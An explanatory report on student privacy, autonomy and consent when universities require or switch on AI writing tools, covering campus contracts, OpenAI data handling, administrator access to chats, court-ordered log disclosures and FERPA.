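# Student privacy, autonomy and consent when universities require AI writing tools

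## What required and default use mean, and how common they are

Universities have been building commercial language models into their teaching since shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of these arrangements involve either required use or default use. Required use means that a student must use an AI tool to complete a course, an assignment or a degree. Some instructors set assignments that can be completed only with an AI tool, and a few universities have made AI coursework a condition of graduation. Default use means that an AI feature is already on in software that students have to use, so that avoiding it takes effort or is impossible. Many universities supply word processors and course websites that come with AI features switched on.

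Suppose a first-year student takes a compulsory writing course. The first essay is about an event that changed her family, and the instructor tells the class to draft it with a chatbot, revise it, and hand in both versions with the conversation. She does not want an account with the chatbot's maker, and the instructor, who means well and has thirty other students, asks her why.

She might answer that the essay is about her family, and that the company would get the draft, her questions about it, her email address and a fair idea of when she works. That is a concern about privacy, or who gets her data. Or she might say that she took the course to learn how to start from a blank page, and that a fluent machine draft would settle what the essay is about before she had worked it out. That is a concern about autonomy, or whether she controls how she writes and thinks, and it would remain even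 if the company promised to delete everything immediately. The instructor might reply that the sign-up page will ask for her agreement, but she will click the button because the essay counts towards her grade. The question of consent is whether an agreement given on those terms means anything.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. If a university ran the model on its own servers, it could keep the family essay away from any company, but the student would still start from a machine's draft. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes how Jennifer Trainor, an English professor at San Francisco State University, has students brainstorm and draft by hand in class, then lets them edit with AI if they reflect on the changes. This protects the drafting but does not affect where the text goes once a student pastes it into an AI tool.

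### What happens to a prompt, and whose account it is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The student types a prompt, such as an instruction, a question or a pasted paragraph. With a commercial chatbot, her browser sends the prompt, usually with the earlier parts of the conversation, to computers that the company runs or rents, and the model builds a reply one piece at a time. The model can comment only on text it receives, so a student who wants comments on a draft has to submit the draft. Contract terms and account settings, not the technology, determine whether the company then stores the text, lets staff read it or trains later models on it.

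The terms depend on who provides the account. A consumer account, free or paid, is one that a student opens as the company's customer, under its public terms. The university is not a party to that agreement, even if she opened the account because a course syllabus told her to. An institutional account is one that the university provides under its own contract with the company, such as an account on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's university version. Cal State Fullerton says in its *ChatGPT General FAQ* that its contract keeps OpenAI from training models on users' chats, that nobody monitors individual conversations, and that the university system collects only basic statistics on use. Google similarly promises universities that, in its own AI tools, it neither reviews their data nor trains models on it.

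Such terms reduce the privacy concern but don't always reassure the people they protect. The Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) reported that students preferred the free version of ChatGPT to ChatGPT Edu because they feared someone could monitor their use of the Edu version. Fullerton's assurances contradict that fear, but it is not unreasonable, because a student with an institutional account has to trust the university that grades her as well as the company, while a student with a consumer account has to trust only the company.

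### Degrees of compulsion

The clearest form of required use is an assignment that names a tool. In *What Happens When Universities Offer a “Critical Embrace” of AI?*, Huynh (2025) describes a Boston University professor who asked a humanities class to prompt ChatGPT for an essay on Plato's *Republic* and then criticise the result in their own writing. This poses little threat to the student's autonomy, since she writes the whole critique herself and ChatGPT's essay is only the text she criticises. Her prompt need not contain anything about her either. The family essay is equally compulsory, but it requires the student to give up far more. Judging whether a requirement is fair therefore means considering separately how binding it is and how much the student gives up.

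A degree-wide requirement is less closely tied to any particular product. Ohio State University announced its AI Fluency initiative in June 2025, and Fortune reported it in the strongest terms, under the headline *Ohio State University is requiring every student to use AI in class* (Nolan, 2025). The university's own wording is looser. On its *AI Fluency* page, it promises that every student from the class of 2029 onward will graduate fluent in applying AI to their field. Students are to learn this through a required first-year seminar, workshops and an optional course on generative AI. The initiative began with the seminar. According to Ohio State's *Introduction to AI embedded in Launch Seminar* (2025), the seminar gained three AI modules, on how generative AI works, how to use it effectively and ethically, and how to use it throughout a university career, and the university expected close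 to 5,000 students to take them in autumn 2025.

Most of the required use is still to come. Ohio State (2026) announced in January that its colleges had drawn up plans to put AI into every major. The plans will reach nearly 53,000 undergraduates once the colleges carry them out. Students will start with AI in introductory coursework, then use it in assignments and projects, and many will finish with a final project that uses it. The plans add no credits or time to the degree. This mostly helps students, but it also means that much of the AI work is likely to be in courses the major already requires, so students who object cannot avoid it by dropping an elective.

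Purdue University's requirement took effect with the class that entered in autumn 2026. According to *Purdue's AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*, 22 courses of one to four credits each satisfy the requirement, and the university revised more than 300 plans of study to make room for them. The university says the initiative is "not focused on teaching students how to operate AI tools" and stresses judgement about when AI suits a task. A student could in principle meet such a requirement without using a chatbot, but one qualifying course teaches students to apply AI tools in finance, and another has them develop AI-enabled solutions for the food industry. Every Purdue undergraduate in the new class must therefore study AI, but whether they must use a particular company's product depends on which course they choose and who teaches it. At either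 university, course syllabi show more about required use than the degree rule does.

In default use, no one tells students to use the tool. Google turns on the features of Gemini, its language model, in the package of Docs, Drive and Gmail that it sells to universities, unless an administrator turns them off. Even with Gemini off in Drive, a student working in Gmail can still ask it about a Drive file. Gemini is also on by default for users of all ages in Classroom, Google's course-management tool, according to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. A student whose course runs on Google Docs can ignore the writing help, but the university's administrators decide whether it is available.

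Canvas, which many universities use to post readings and collect work, shows how much the setting can vary for a single product. Its AI features are called IgniteAI.

- Stevens Institute of Technology, in *Canvas IgniteAI*, lists every one of them as disabled by default in all courses.
- Montclair State University made a set of them available in all courses from spring 2026, but each instructor has to enable them, apart from a translation tool in the inbox.
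- Rutgers University stopped to look first. Rutgers' *Temporary pause on IgniteAI features in Canvas* (2026) put the features on hold while staff reviewed data privacy and intellectual property, among other things.

An AI model can process a student's work even if she never uses an AI tool. Santa Rosa Junior College's *New AI Features in Canvas* describes a button that summarises a discussion thread with generative AI. Only teachers see the summary, and the students who wrote the thread have not chosen to have their posts processed.

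The weakest form is a campus licence that nobody has to use. In the summer of 2025 Boston University emailed its students about TerrierGPT, a free gateway to several companies' models. A student who never opens it loses no marks and can finish every course, so such a licence is not required use. It isn't default use either, as long as it stays a separate website that students must choose to visit.

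A campus licence can lead to required use quite quickly, even if the university never decides to require it. An instructor who hesitated to assign a chatbot because some students would have to pay for a good one no longer has that reason once the licence starts, and can require the tool with one line in a syllabus. Use can also become required more slowly, through rising expectations. If most of a class drafts with AI and the instructor starts to set longer assignments or tighter deadlines to match, a student is still formally free to abstain but gets a worse grade for it. Huynh's interviews at Boston University suggest that students feel this pressure early. A sophomore there said that the offer of TerrierGPT "sort of seems like peer pressure", and a senior in data science said the consensus in her major was that students will need to use AI efficiently whether or not they want to.

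### From early 2023 to the California State contract

In early 2023 hardly any of this was in place. Campus Technology's *More than Half of Students Will Use AI Writing Tools* (2023) reported a survey from that spring in which nearly half of students had tried an AI writing tool, 71% of instructors and administrators never had, and 3% of institutions had a formal policy. According to Every Learner Everywhere, an organisation that works on digital teaching, the spring 2026 edition of an annual survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners was the first in which more than half of each group (students, faculty and administrators) said they used AI every week.

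Between those dates, universities began to buy AI tools. California State University (CSU), a public system of 22 campuses with about 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, made the largest purchase. It announced its partnership with OpenAI on 4 February 2025 (Fore and Suarez, 2025, *ChatGPT’s biggest deployment yet*) and awarded the contract without competing bids. Press accounts usually give the first price as $17 million. LAist, a Los Angeles newsroom, obtained the records and reported in *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* that the price was $1.9 million for the first six months of 2025 and $15 million for the following year, a total of $16.9 million. In May 2026 CSU renewed for three years at $13 million a year, with an option to cancel each year. A CSU spokesperson confirmed the renewal price.

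| Period | Price | People covered | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.9 million | 40,000 | about $95 (six-month cost of $47.50, doubled) |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| Each year of the renewal | $13 million | 675,000 | about $19 |

California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* lists the new price as $1.60 per user without giving a period. It must be per month, since $13 million divided by 675,000 people and twelve months comes to $1.60. The FAQ puts the nearest competitor's price at $8 a month, which would have been about $65 million a year for that many people. The 675,000 is a maximum, well above the roughly 533,000 students and staff now at CSU, and the renewal lets students keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate. Divided among current students and staff, the cost is about $24 per person a year, or $2 a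 month.

*CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports, using figures from the education news outlet EdSource, that about 47% of students and staff had activated the ChatGPT accounts CSU offers. At that rate, CSU pays roughly $52 a year for each activated account. A CSU survey in autumn 2025, with more than 94,000 responses, suggests that even fewer students use the CSU version. In that survey, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the version CSU pays for, and the vast majority used the free one. If an instructor on a campus with a licence just says "use ChatGPT", many students will probably use consumer accounts.

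The low take-up also confirms that the CSU licence by itself is optional. How optional it feels depends on the campus. At Fullerton, people had to submit a request to opt in, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Introducing ChatGPT Edu*. Stanislaus moved existing ChatGPT accounts into the university's workspace and cancelled any paid subscriptions, according to Stan State's *Use of ChatGPT*. Account holders who preferred to stay outside the workspace could export and delete their history and manually move to a personal email address.

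CSU says in its FAQ that participation in AI is voluntary, but the passage is about faculty, who "retain full authority over their classrooms, teaching methods and course syllabus". An instructor can use that authority to keep ChatGPT out of a course or to require it, and CSU makes no equivalent statement for students.

Nik Janos and Zach Justus, two professors at the Chico campus who support the contract, argued in an opinion piece quoted by Local News Matters (2026) that without ChatGPT Edu, students and staff would have less secure data and some students would be left with the limited free version. On this view, students will use these tools anyway, so the university may as well supply a safer one. This is a good argument for having a licence but not for requiring anyone to use the tool, since it concerns students who already use AI, and NPR found others on the same campuses who refuse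 to engage with AI at all. The student association complained that CSU had neither consulted nor notified it before completing the first contract. CSU replies to its critics that an advisory committee that includes students unanimously recommended the renewal.

Other universities, including Syracuse, Dartmouth and Minnesota, have signed similar deals. *Global Higher Education LLM Landscape* (Bacsich, 2026) lists campus-wide or national agreements for ChatGPT Edu in Italy, Estonia, India and elsewhere. Bacsich compiled the list with an AI agent, and some entries rest only on OpenAI's announcements, so it is more useful for judging the scale of adoption than for counting agreements.

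### How many people have to use AI

The number of AI licences is a poor measure of how many students are required to use AI, and the number of students using it is a worse one. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 used generative AI to help with assessed work. Stephenson and Armstrong expect that universities will encourage or require many of these students to do so, but they did not measure how many. Asked whether their institution encourages AI use, 37% of the students agreed and 36% disagreed. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of 3,801 students used AI in their coursework at least weekly in October 2025, while 53% said their school discouraged or prohibited it.

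The most recent figure for required use comes from the *Student AI Survey* by Honorlock, a company that sells software for supervising online exams. Honorlock polled 1,005 US students aged 18 to 34 in September 2025. In the survey, 56% said an instructor had required them to use AI on at least one assignment, and 22% said this had happened in several courses. Three quarters of the sample were women, and Honorlock has a commercial interest in showing that AI use is widespread. Honorlock also counted grammar checkers such as Grammarly as AI tools elsewhere in the questionnaire, so some of the 56% may have been thinking of an instruction to check spelling and style.

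An older poll produced a surprisingly similar number. Nam (2023), in *56% of College Students Have Used AI on Assignments or Exams*, found that 53% of 1,000 US students had already had coursework requiring AI by October 2023. In the same poll, only 56% said they had used AI on assignments or exams at all. Either almost everyone who had used AI did so because an instructor required it, which is hard to believe, or students answered the question loosely. The two polls drew on different panels, so the three-point difference between them isn't evidence of a trend.

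Still, a figure of about half is plausible even if few instructors require AI, because each student has many instructors. If one instructor in ten set an AI assignment, and a student took eight courses with instructors drawn at random, her chance of getting at least one such assignment would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, and her chance of getting one in two or more courses would be about 19%. Those numbers are close to Honorlock's. They are also consistent with the CSU survey, in which 61.4% of students disagreed that their professors encourage AI in coursework, since a student can have one professor who requires AI and seven who discourage it.

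Faculty report a much higher rate than one in ten. In *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of 1,057 college teachers conducted in late 2025 by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, 45% said they set assignments that specifically require students to use and assess generative AI (17% "a lot" and 28% "a little"). The organisers call the survey non-scientific and say its results do not generalise to all faculty. People with something to say about AI were presumably more likely to respond.

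The best-known numbers on default use concern staff. In December 2024, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) emailed a survey to 5,000 randomly selected members and received about 500 replies (around 10%) in two weeks. In the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, 15% of respondents said they were required to use AI. Nearly 81% said they had to use platforms such as Canvas or Google's suite, which have built-in predictive analytics that can, for instance, use a student's logged activity to estimate how she is likely to do. Respondents were describing their own jobs, and the AAUP does not present them as representative even of its membership. Predictive analytics is also different from a chatbot that helps with an essay, so the 81% figure covers more than default use of AI writing tools.

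The AAUP's committee inferred from the gap between the two figures that many academics may be using AI-enabled software without realising it. The same is likely true of students, who log in to the same platforms with less say over the settings. A questionnaire is a poor way to find out, since students cannot report a feature they do not know is on. Someone would have to check each university's administrator settings.

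## Tracing what a tool collects and who can read it

The student with the family essay can use ChatGPT without signing in, with a consumer account, or with an institutional ChatGPT Edu account. The text takes much the same route in all three cases.

Western University's *Conversational AI is a Privacy Trap that's Easy to Ignore* describes how a student's draft reaches an AI model. Her browser encrypts the draft and sends it to a data centre, most likely in the United States, where the AI company's computers decrypt it. Software then adds any personal settings and the company's standing instructions before the model processes the text. Meanwhile, a separate system scans the draft for breaches of the company's rules and may flag it for a person to read. The encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the draft on the way from reading it, but the company can still read it.

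### From sign-up to deletion

A student who opens a consumer account gives OpenAI her name, contact details and date of birth. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), her browser and device, her rough location and the time of each request. If she doesn't sign in, OpenAI still receives most of this technical data. It also receives her name if she pastes in a draft with the usual heading of name, course and instructor.

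When a student uses a ChatGPT Edu account, the university supplies her identity. The university's contract and internal rules apply to her chats instead of OpenAI's public privacy policy. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, she has to ask her administrator for a copy of her data.

If a student opens a consumer ChatGPT account with a university email address, OpenAI may tell the university that the account exists so that the university can add the student to its workspace, its own closed section of ChatGPT. If the university later claims the account, its administrators may gain access to the data in it. By then, the student may not be able to change the address. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that OpenAI doesn't currently support changing it once the university has a verified workspace. A student who wants to keep a consumer account out of the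 university's reach can open it with a private address.

OpenAI's current terms for each stage are as follows.

| Stage | Without signing in | Free personal account | ChatGPT Edu account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | No name or email | Name, contact details, date of birth | University login, name and email |
| Automatic data | IP address, browser, device, time, rough location | The same, tied to her account | Sign-in, device and usage data, which administrators may also see |
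| Prompt and uploaded file | OpenAI receives the full text | The same | The same |
| Safety scan | OpenAI monitors content for misuse | The same | OpenAI can enforce its usage policies |
| Storage | As long as OpenAI needs it, with no fixed period | Until she deletes the chat | Until she deletes the chat or the university's retention period ends |
| Reading by OpenAI staff or contractors | For four listed reasons | For the same four reasons | Depends on the university's contract |
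| Reading by the university | No access | No access, unless it claims the account | Possible, if a workspace owner grants access |
| Training | On until she turns it off in that browser | On until she turns it off in her account | Off, unless the university opts in |
| Advertising | Possible | Yes, where OpenAI runs ads | None |
| Deletion | No account to delete it from | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Within 30 days, with exceptions, but the university may have its own copy |

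OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, which is hard for students to follow when they are assigned an essay about something that changed their family.

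Training on a chat means using its text to adjust the model. In ChatGPT, the setting that controls this is called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default in the free version and in the Plus and Pro subscriptions. Students can turn it off even when they aren't signed in, but then the choice applies only to that browser, so they would have to repeat it on a library computer.

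Opting out of training covers only new conversations, and it has an exception. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if she has opted out. An instructor who told a class to turn training off and then rate the chatbot's suggestions would be making those conversations available for training again. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but it does not promise to remove all of it.

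OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it needs to keep it for legal or security reasons, or has already de-identified it and cut its link to the account. If a company has used an essay for training before the student deletes it, the company may have a copy that she cannot withdraw. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, in which case deleting the conversation does not delete the file. A student who uploads her essay as a document should check for it in both places.

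A temporary chat is probably the best option for a student who has to use a consumer account. OpenAI doesn't train on it or add it to her history, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If she must hand in the conversation with her essay, she will need to copy it before she closes the window.

#### Advertising in the free version

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below replies in the free version and Go, a paid plan, and can also appear when nobody has signed in. OpenAI chooses them based partly on the subject of the current chat. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations.

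Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not the chats, and OpenAI keeps ads out of chats about health, mental health and politics. A student working on an essay about a parent's illness should therefore see no ads, but an essay about her family's move might prompt an ad for a moving company. Students can turn off the ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools.

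Other data does move between OpenAI and marketing companies. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, reported that the privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was the first in which OpenAI explicitly said that it receives purchase data from advertisers. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reported that the company might also send identifiers, such as email addresses, to advertising platforms to promote its own products. None of this data includes the student's essay, but an instructor who requires a free account is also signing students up for the company's marketing unless they change their settings.

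#### Other companies' chatbots

Many AI companies besides OpenAI say they train on consumer chats, as ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported in September. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out, and that it would keep the chats of those who didn't for up to five years. It exempted its university product. Google warned in its 2025 notice for the consumer Gemini app that people review some conversations and that it could keep these for up to three years, even after the user deleted their history. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on consumer Copilot chats unless users opted out, and exempted people signed in with a work or university account.

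All of these companies revise their terms often. Close to the date of the assignment, an instructor who plans to require a tool should read the current terms for the exact type of account the class will use.

### Who can read a chat on a university account

A promise that text is "not used for training" does not specify who can read it. On ChatGPT Edu, a university can obtain its students' conversations through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which passes workspace records to legal and security software.

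According to OpenAI, a workspace owner can create a key (a credential for a piece of software) with permission to fetch conversation messages. Ordinary administrators, who rank below owners, cannot grant that permission. Whoever controls the key can retrieve the messages, including those in chats that a student has locked with a PIN, because the PIN works only inside ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps the message logs for 30 days, but a university can download them continuously and store them for as long as its policies allow. The university's copy may therefore include chats that a student has deleted.

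Universities have ordinary reasons to want such a system. Their lawyers may need to find documents for a court case, and their security staff may run software that looks for leaked passwords or patient records. This software can scan every message without a person reading any of them. Relativity, which lawyers use to search large collections of documents, is the only outside product that OpenAI currently lists as supporting its updated message logs. An instructor does not get access just by teaching the course. Although universities are likely to use the platform in these ways, it gives the text to anyone the owner authorises.

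A workspace owner can grant access to chats on OpenAI's servers, so where the chats are stored makes little difference to who can read them. After talking to Duke University's AI team, a student employee wrote on the university's AI site that nobody from Duke will be looking at the chats because OpenAI stores them and Duke doesn't. The student may well be right that nobody at Duke reads them, but if so, it is because Duke has decided not to.

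Colorado's wording is more careful. In *ChatGPT Edu*, CU Boulder states that its IT staff "cannot view individual conversations", but that authorised officials may request specific data through legal processes. Its FAQ adds that staff and faculty cannot view chats "except when necessary for legal or compliance purposes", and that the campus security team may then have to get the data from OpenAI. These statements are compatible, because an IT worker without the necessary permission can't open a student's chat, while an official with a legal reason can have someone retrieve it. Whether a reason is good enough depends partly on whether FERPA covers the chats. But "cannot" here refers to the permissions and rules Colorado has set, and the software itself would allow more access.

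A university can change its rules without changing the software, and a company can change terms that users relied on. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such changes, recorded that on 28 May 2026 OpenAI replaced a statement that only end users can view their conversations with one allowing workspace administrators to view, export and delete them. The old text resembles OpenAI's earlier description of its plan for small businesses, so the change probably didn't affect Edu, where administrators already controlled retention.

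The Cal State students who feared that someone could monitor ChatGPT Edu were right that the software allows it, whatever Fullerton promises about what its staff do. But the free version they preferred shows ads and uses their chats for training by default, and OpenAI's contractors may read them. Which account is better depends on whom the student has more reason to worry about. A student might reasonably use the free version to write about a conflict with her department and ChatGPT Edu to write about her mother's divorce.

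Students can ask their university who has permission to retrieve conversation messages and whether the university downloads the logs. If nobody has that permission, telling students so would reassure them more than a general statement that chats are private.

### What the usage record gives away

Even if nobody reads the chats, the university may collect metadata about them. Colorado publishes the full list of fields it collects, which few universities seem to do. The record of an invented student, Dana Reyes, might look like this on Friday 30 October 2026, the day her essay is due.

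| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name and role | Dana Reyes, student |
| Department | English |
| Account status | Active |
| First active day in the period | 8 September 2026 |
| Last active day | 29 October 2026 |
| Message count | 412 |
| Rank among users by messages | 1,903 |
| Projects created | 1 |

An official could tell that Reyes used ChatGPT the day before the deadline and that she had sent an average of about eight messages a day since early September. If the official could set the reporting period to a single day, the count would also show how many messages she sent the day before the deadline. Her rank means little without the total number of users, since she would be in the top tenth of a workspace with 20,000 users but near the middle of one with 4,000.

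The official could not tell what any of the messages were about. Reyes may have asked ChatGPT to write her essay, explain a chemistry problem or suggest dinner. The fields give dates but not hours, so they don't show whether she was up all night. If her instructor suspected her of submitting an AI-written draft, the record couldn't show whether he was right, though it might easily strengthen his suspicion.

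Colorado also collects a message count for each ChatGPT project (a folder of related chats). If the count comes with the project's title, a title like "Dad's trial" would reveal more than all the other fields combined.

The report reveals the most about a student who refuses to use the tool. If a course requires ChatGPT Edu and her account status is "invited", or her message count is zero, anyone with the report can tell that she hasn't used the software as required. The university could identify her as a non-user even though she would have disclosed nothing to OpenAI.

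CU Boulder says it uses the metadata to understand adoption and fix reported problems, and it keeps the metadata available for a rolling 90 days. Reyes's activity on 29 October would drop out of view around 27 January, unless someone had saved the report. Neither purpose seems to require a named student's rank. California Polytechnic State University has the same product, but according to its *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*, the campus and the system's head office see only overall counts of active users, messages and tools.

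#### The exposure at Oxford

In 2026, Luc Rocher, an associate professor at the University of Oxford, found that colleagues could see metadata about one another's work through Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, which comes with ChatGPT Edu. Users can connect Codex to repositories, which are folders of code and other files on the website GitHub. In *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities (exclusive)*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that thousands of people at a university could see the names of repositories that others had connected, including private ones. Rocher could also see how often someone had used ChatGPT on a project and when the conversations began. The exposure affected several universities.

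Rocher worked out from the metadata that an Oxford student was using OpenAI's tools to prepare an article for submission, and the student confirmed it. He could do this although nobody gained access to private code or repository contents, and nothing was visible outside each university. He raised the matter with both Oxford and OpenAI, and went to the press after what he felt was an inadequate response.

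The cause was a sharing option that users had misunderstood, not a break-in. University of Oxford's *Codex and ChatGPT Work* now explains that sharing a Codex environment with the university shows colleagues the user's name, login, repository name, number of tasks and creation date, and that choosing "Only You" prevents this. Oxford also restricts this cloud version of Codex to staff. Few students will connect a repository to write a first-year essay, but the case matters to them because it involved real people and an actual inference, and because the readers were colleagues rather than administrators with a legal reason to look.

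### When the student graduates

A student who leaves the university keeps her consumer account and everything in it until she deletes it, but she loses her institutional account. Cal Poly removes graduates from its workspace when their extra year of access ends. The university offers no way to export conversations, so it advises people to copy anything they want to keep before they go. OpenAI lets Edu workspaces offer exports, but only if an administrator turns the feature on.

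How long OpenAI keeps the chats after the graduate loses access to them depends on the university's setting, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. If the university has chosen a fixed period, such as 90 or 180 days, the chats and files expire at the end of it. If it has chosen indefinite retention, they stay and would reappear if the graduate rejoined. Her projects pass to a workspace owner, but the transfer doesn't let the owner see the conversations in them.

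A graduate can therefore lose access to her own conversation about her family while the university's workspace still stores it. The simplest precaution is to copy what she wants to keep and delete the rest before she loses access. Universities could help by telling students the retention period when they first log in, because few will think to ask four years later.

### Chats as evidence in the New York Times lawsuit

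A court may also order a company to keep or disclose chats. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In 2025 they persuaded the court to make OpenAI preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones, in case they contained evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that the order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions but not ChatGPT Edu.

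For a few months, a student with a consumer account could delete a chat and OpenAI would still have a copy in secure storage. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. As of October, it still held some data from April to September at the publishers' insistence, and said that only a small legal and security team could access it.

The publishers also asked to read a sample of conversations, at first 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, but later tried to hand over only those that a search connected to the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein accepted that users had privacy interests in the chats but found that Wang had adequately protected those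 interests by limiting the number, relying on de-identification, and keeping the chats under an existing protective order.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample of 20 million chats came from December 2022 to November 2024. It too left out Edu accounts. Those dates are before the preservation order, and OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, so most of the sample was presumably chats that users had never deleted. An old essay left in a chat history was at much greater risk of disclosure than one the student had deleted before the order.

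In March 2026, Wang ordered a larger disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and news articles. Outputs are the model's replies, but when a student asks for comments on her draft, the reply will often quote or summarise it. Wang's short order left the detailed reasons for a later opinion, and the reporting does not make clear whether it exempted Edu accounts, as the earlier orders had.

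The dispute about the logs continued over the summer. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the publishers had asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, among other things. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by early November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

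The exclusion of Edu accounts is a point in favour of institutional accounts, but it applied only to certain orders in one lawsuit. Someone suing a university could still ask for the chats in its workspace, and the Compliance Platform exists partly to make such requests easy to answer.

### What a model can infer from ordinary prose

The judges relied on de-identification to protect the people whose chats went to the publishers. This works well for a chat about a spreadsheet formula, but a personal essay is much harder to de-identify because the events it describes can reveal who wrote it. If a student writes about her father's bakery burning down in a small town, people from the town will still know whose essay it is after the names are removed.

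Language models have made it easy to infer personal details from ordinary writing. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as age, sex, occupation, income and location. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got about 85% of the attributes right with its first guess and about 95% within three guesses. It used details that a writer would hardly notice, such as one commenter's mention of waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Running the comments through a commercial anonymiser first did not solve the problem.

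The researchers scored the models against the judgements of human readers, and counted only attributes those readers were fairly confident about. The 85% rate therefore applies to people who had already revealed something about themselves, and it would be lower for a random sample of paragraphs. But a first-year essay about a family event contains more personal detail than most Reddit comments, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

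Students' prompts can reveal personal information that their essays don't. A student who asks how to word an extension request, and then whether a landlord can evict someone during term, has described her situation without meaning to. Researchers quoted in University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) found that casual questions can reveal opinions, travel plans and personal circumstances. They are working on software that warns users before they send such questions.

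Chatbots already make some inferences of this kind in normal use. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals that include the time of day she is active and the general topics she discusses. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, which found that ChatGPT had created most of them without being asked and that many contained psychological or personal details. OpenAI's privacy policy says that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but a note that a student is anxious about her brother may still be saved because it helps ChatGPT give a more fitting reply next time.

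ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training. A careful instructor might tell students in the syllabus to turn off training, but a student who does so still has to turn off memory too, or ChatGPT may mention her family in an unrelated conversation.

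## Checking what United States law allows without a student's consent

A student can change the settings on her own account, but she has much less say over what her university gives to a company. In the United States, the main limit on what the university can share is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It applies to every university that takes money from the Department of Education, including through students' federal grants and loans, so it covers most private universities as well as public ones. The rights under FERPA pass from parents to the student when she starts university, even if she is under 18.

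The regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page require a university to get a student's signed and dated consent before it discloses personally identifiable information from her education records (§99.30). The consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. An electronic signature is enough if it authenticates her. Clicking "I agree" on a chatbot's sign-up page does not meet this standard, because the student is accepting the company's terms, not authorising her university to disclose particular records.

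Section 99.31 lists 16 exceptions to the consent requirement, and a university that can rely on one of them does not have to ask the student. An instructor therefore needs to know whether a chat is an education record and, if so, whether an exception applies.

### Whether a chat is an education record

§99.3 defines education records as records that are directly related to a student and "maintained by an educational agency or institution or by a party acting for" it. A student's chat about her family under her university login is directly related to her, but it is harder to say whether the university maintains it.

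The leading case on that word is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Owasso Independent School Dist. No. I-011 v. Falvo* (2002). Kristja Falvo had three children in an Oklahoma school district where teachers had pupils mark each other's work and sometimes call out the scores. She said this embarrassed her children, and sued when the district refused to ban it. An appeals court agreed with her that a score became an education record as soon as a classmate wrote it down.

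The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It read "maintain" in its ordinary sense of preserving or retaining, as a school does when it keeps records in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database. A student who holds a classmate's quiz for a few moments does not maintain it in that sense. The Court also held that the student is not "acting for" the school, because that phrase refers to agents such as teachers and administrators. It noted that FERPA gives parents a hearing to contest inaccurate records, and doubted that Congress wanted hearings about every spelling test.

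The Court limited its holding to grades that a teacher has not yet collected and recorded. It left open whether FERPA protects the grades on individual assignments once students hand them in. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but called the Court's reasoning "incurably confusing". He argued that FERPA's exception for notes that a teacher keeps to herself would be pointless if only centrally filed documents counted as records.

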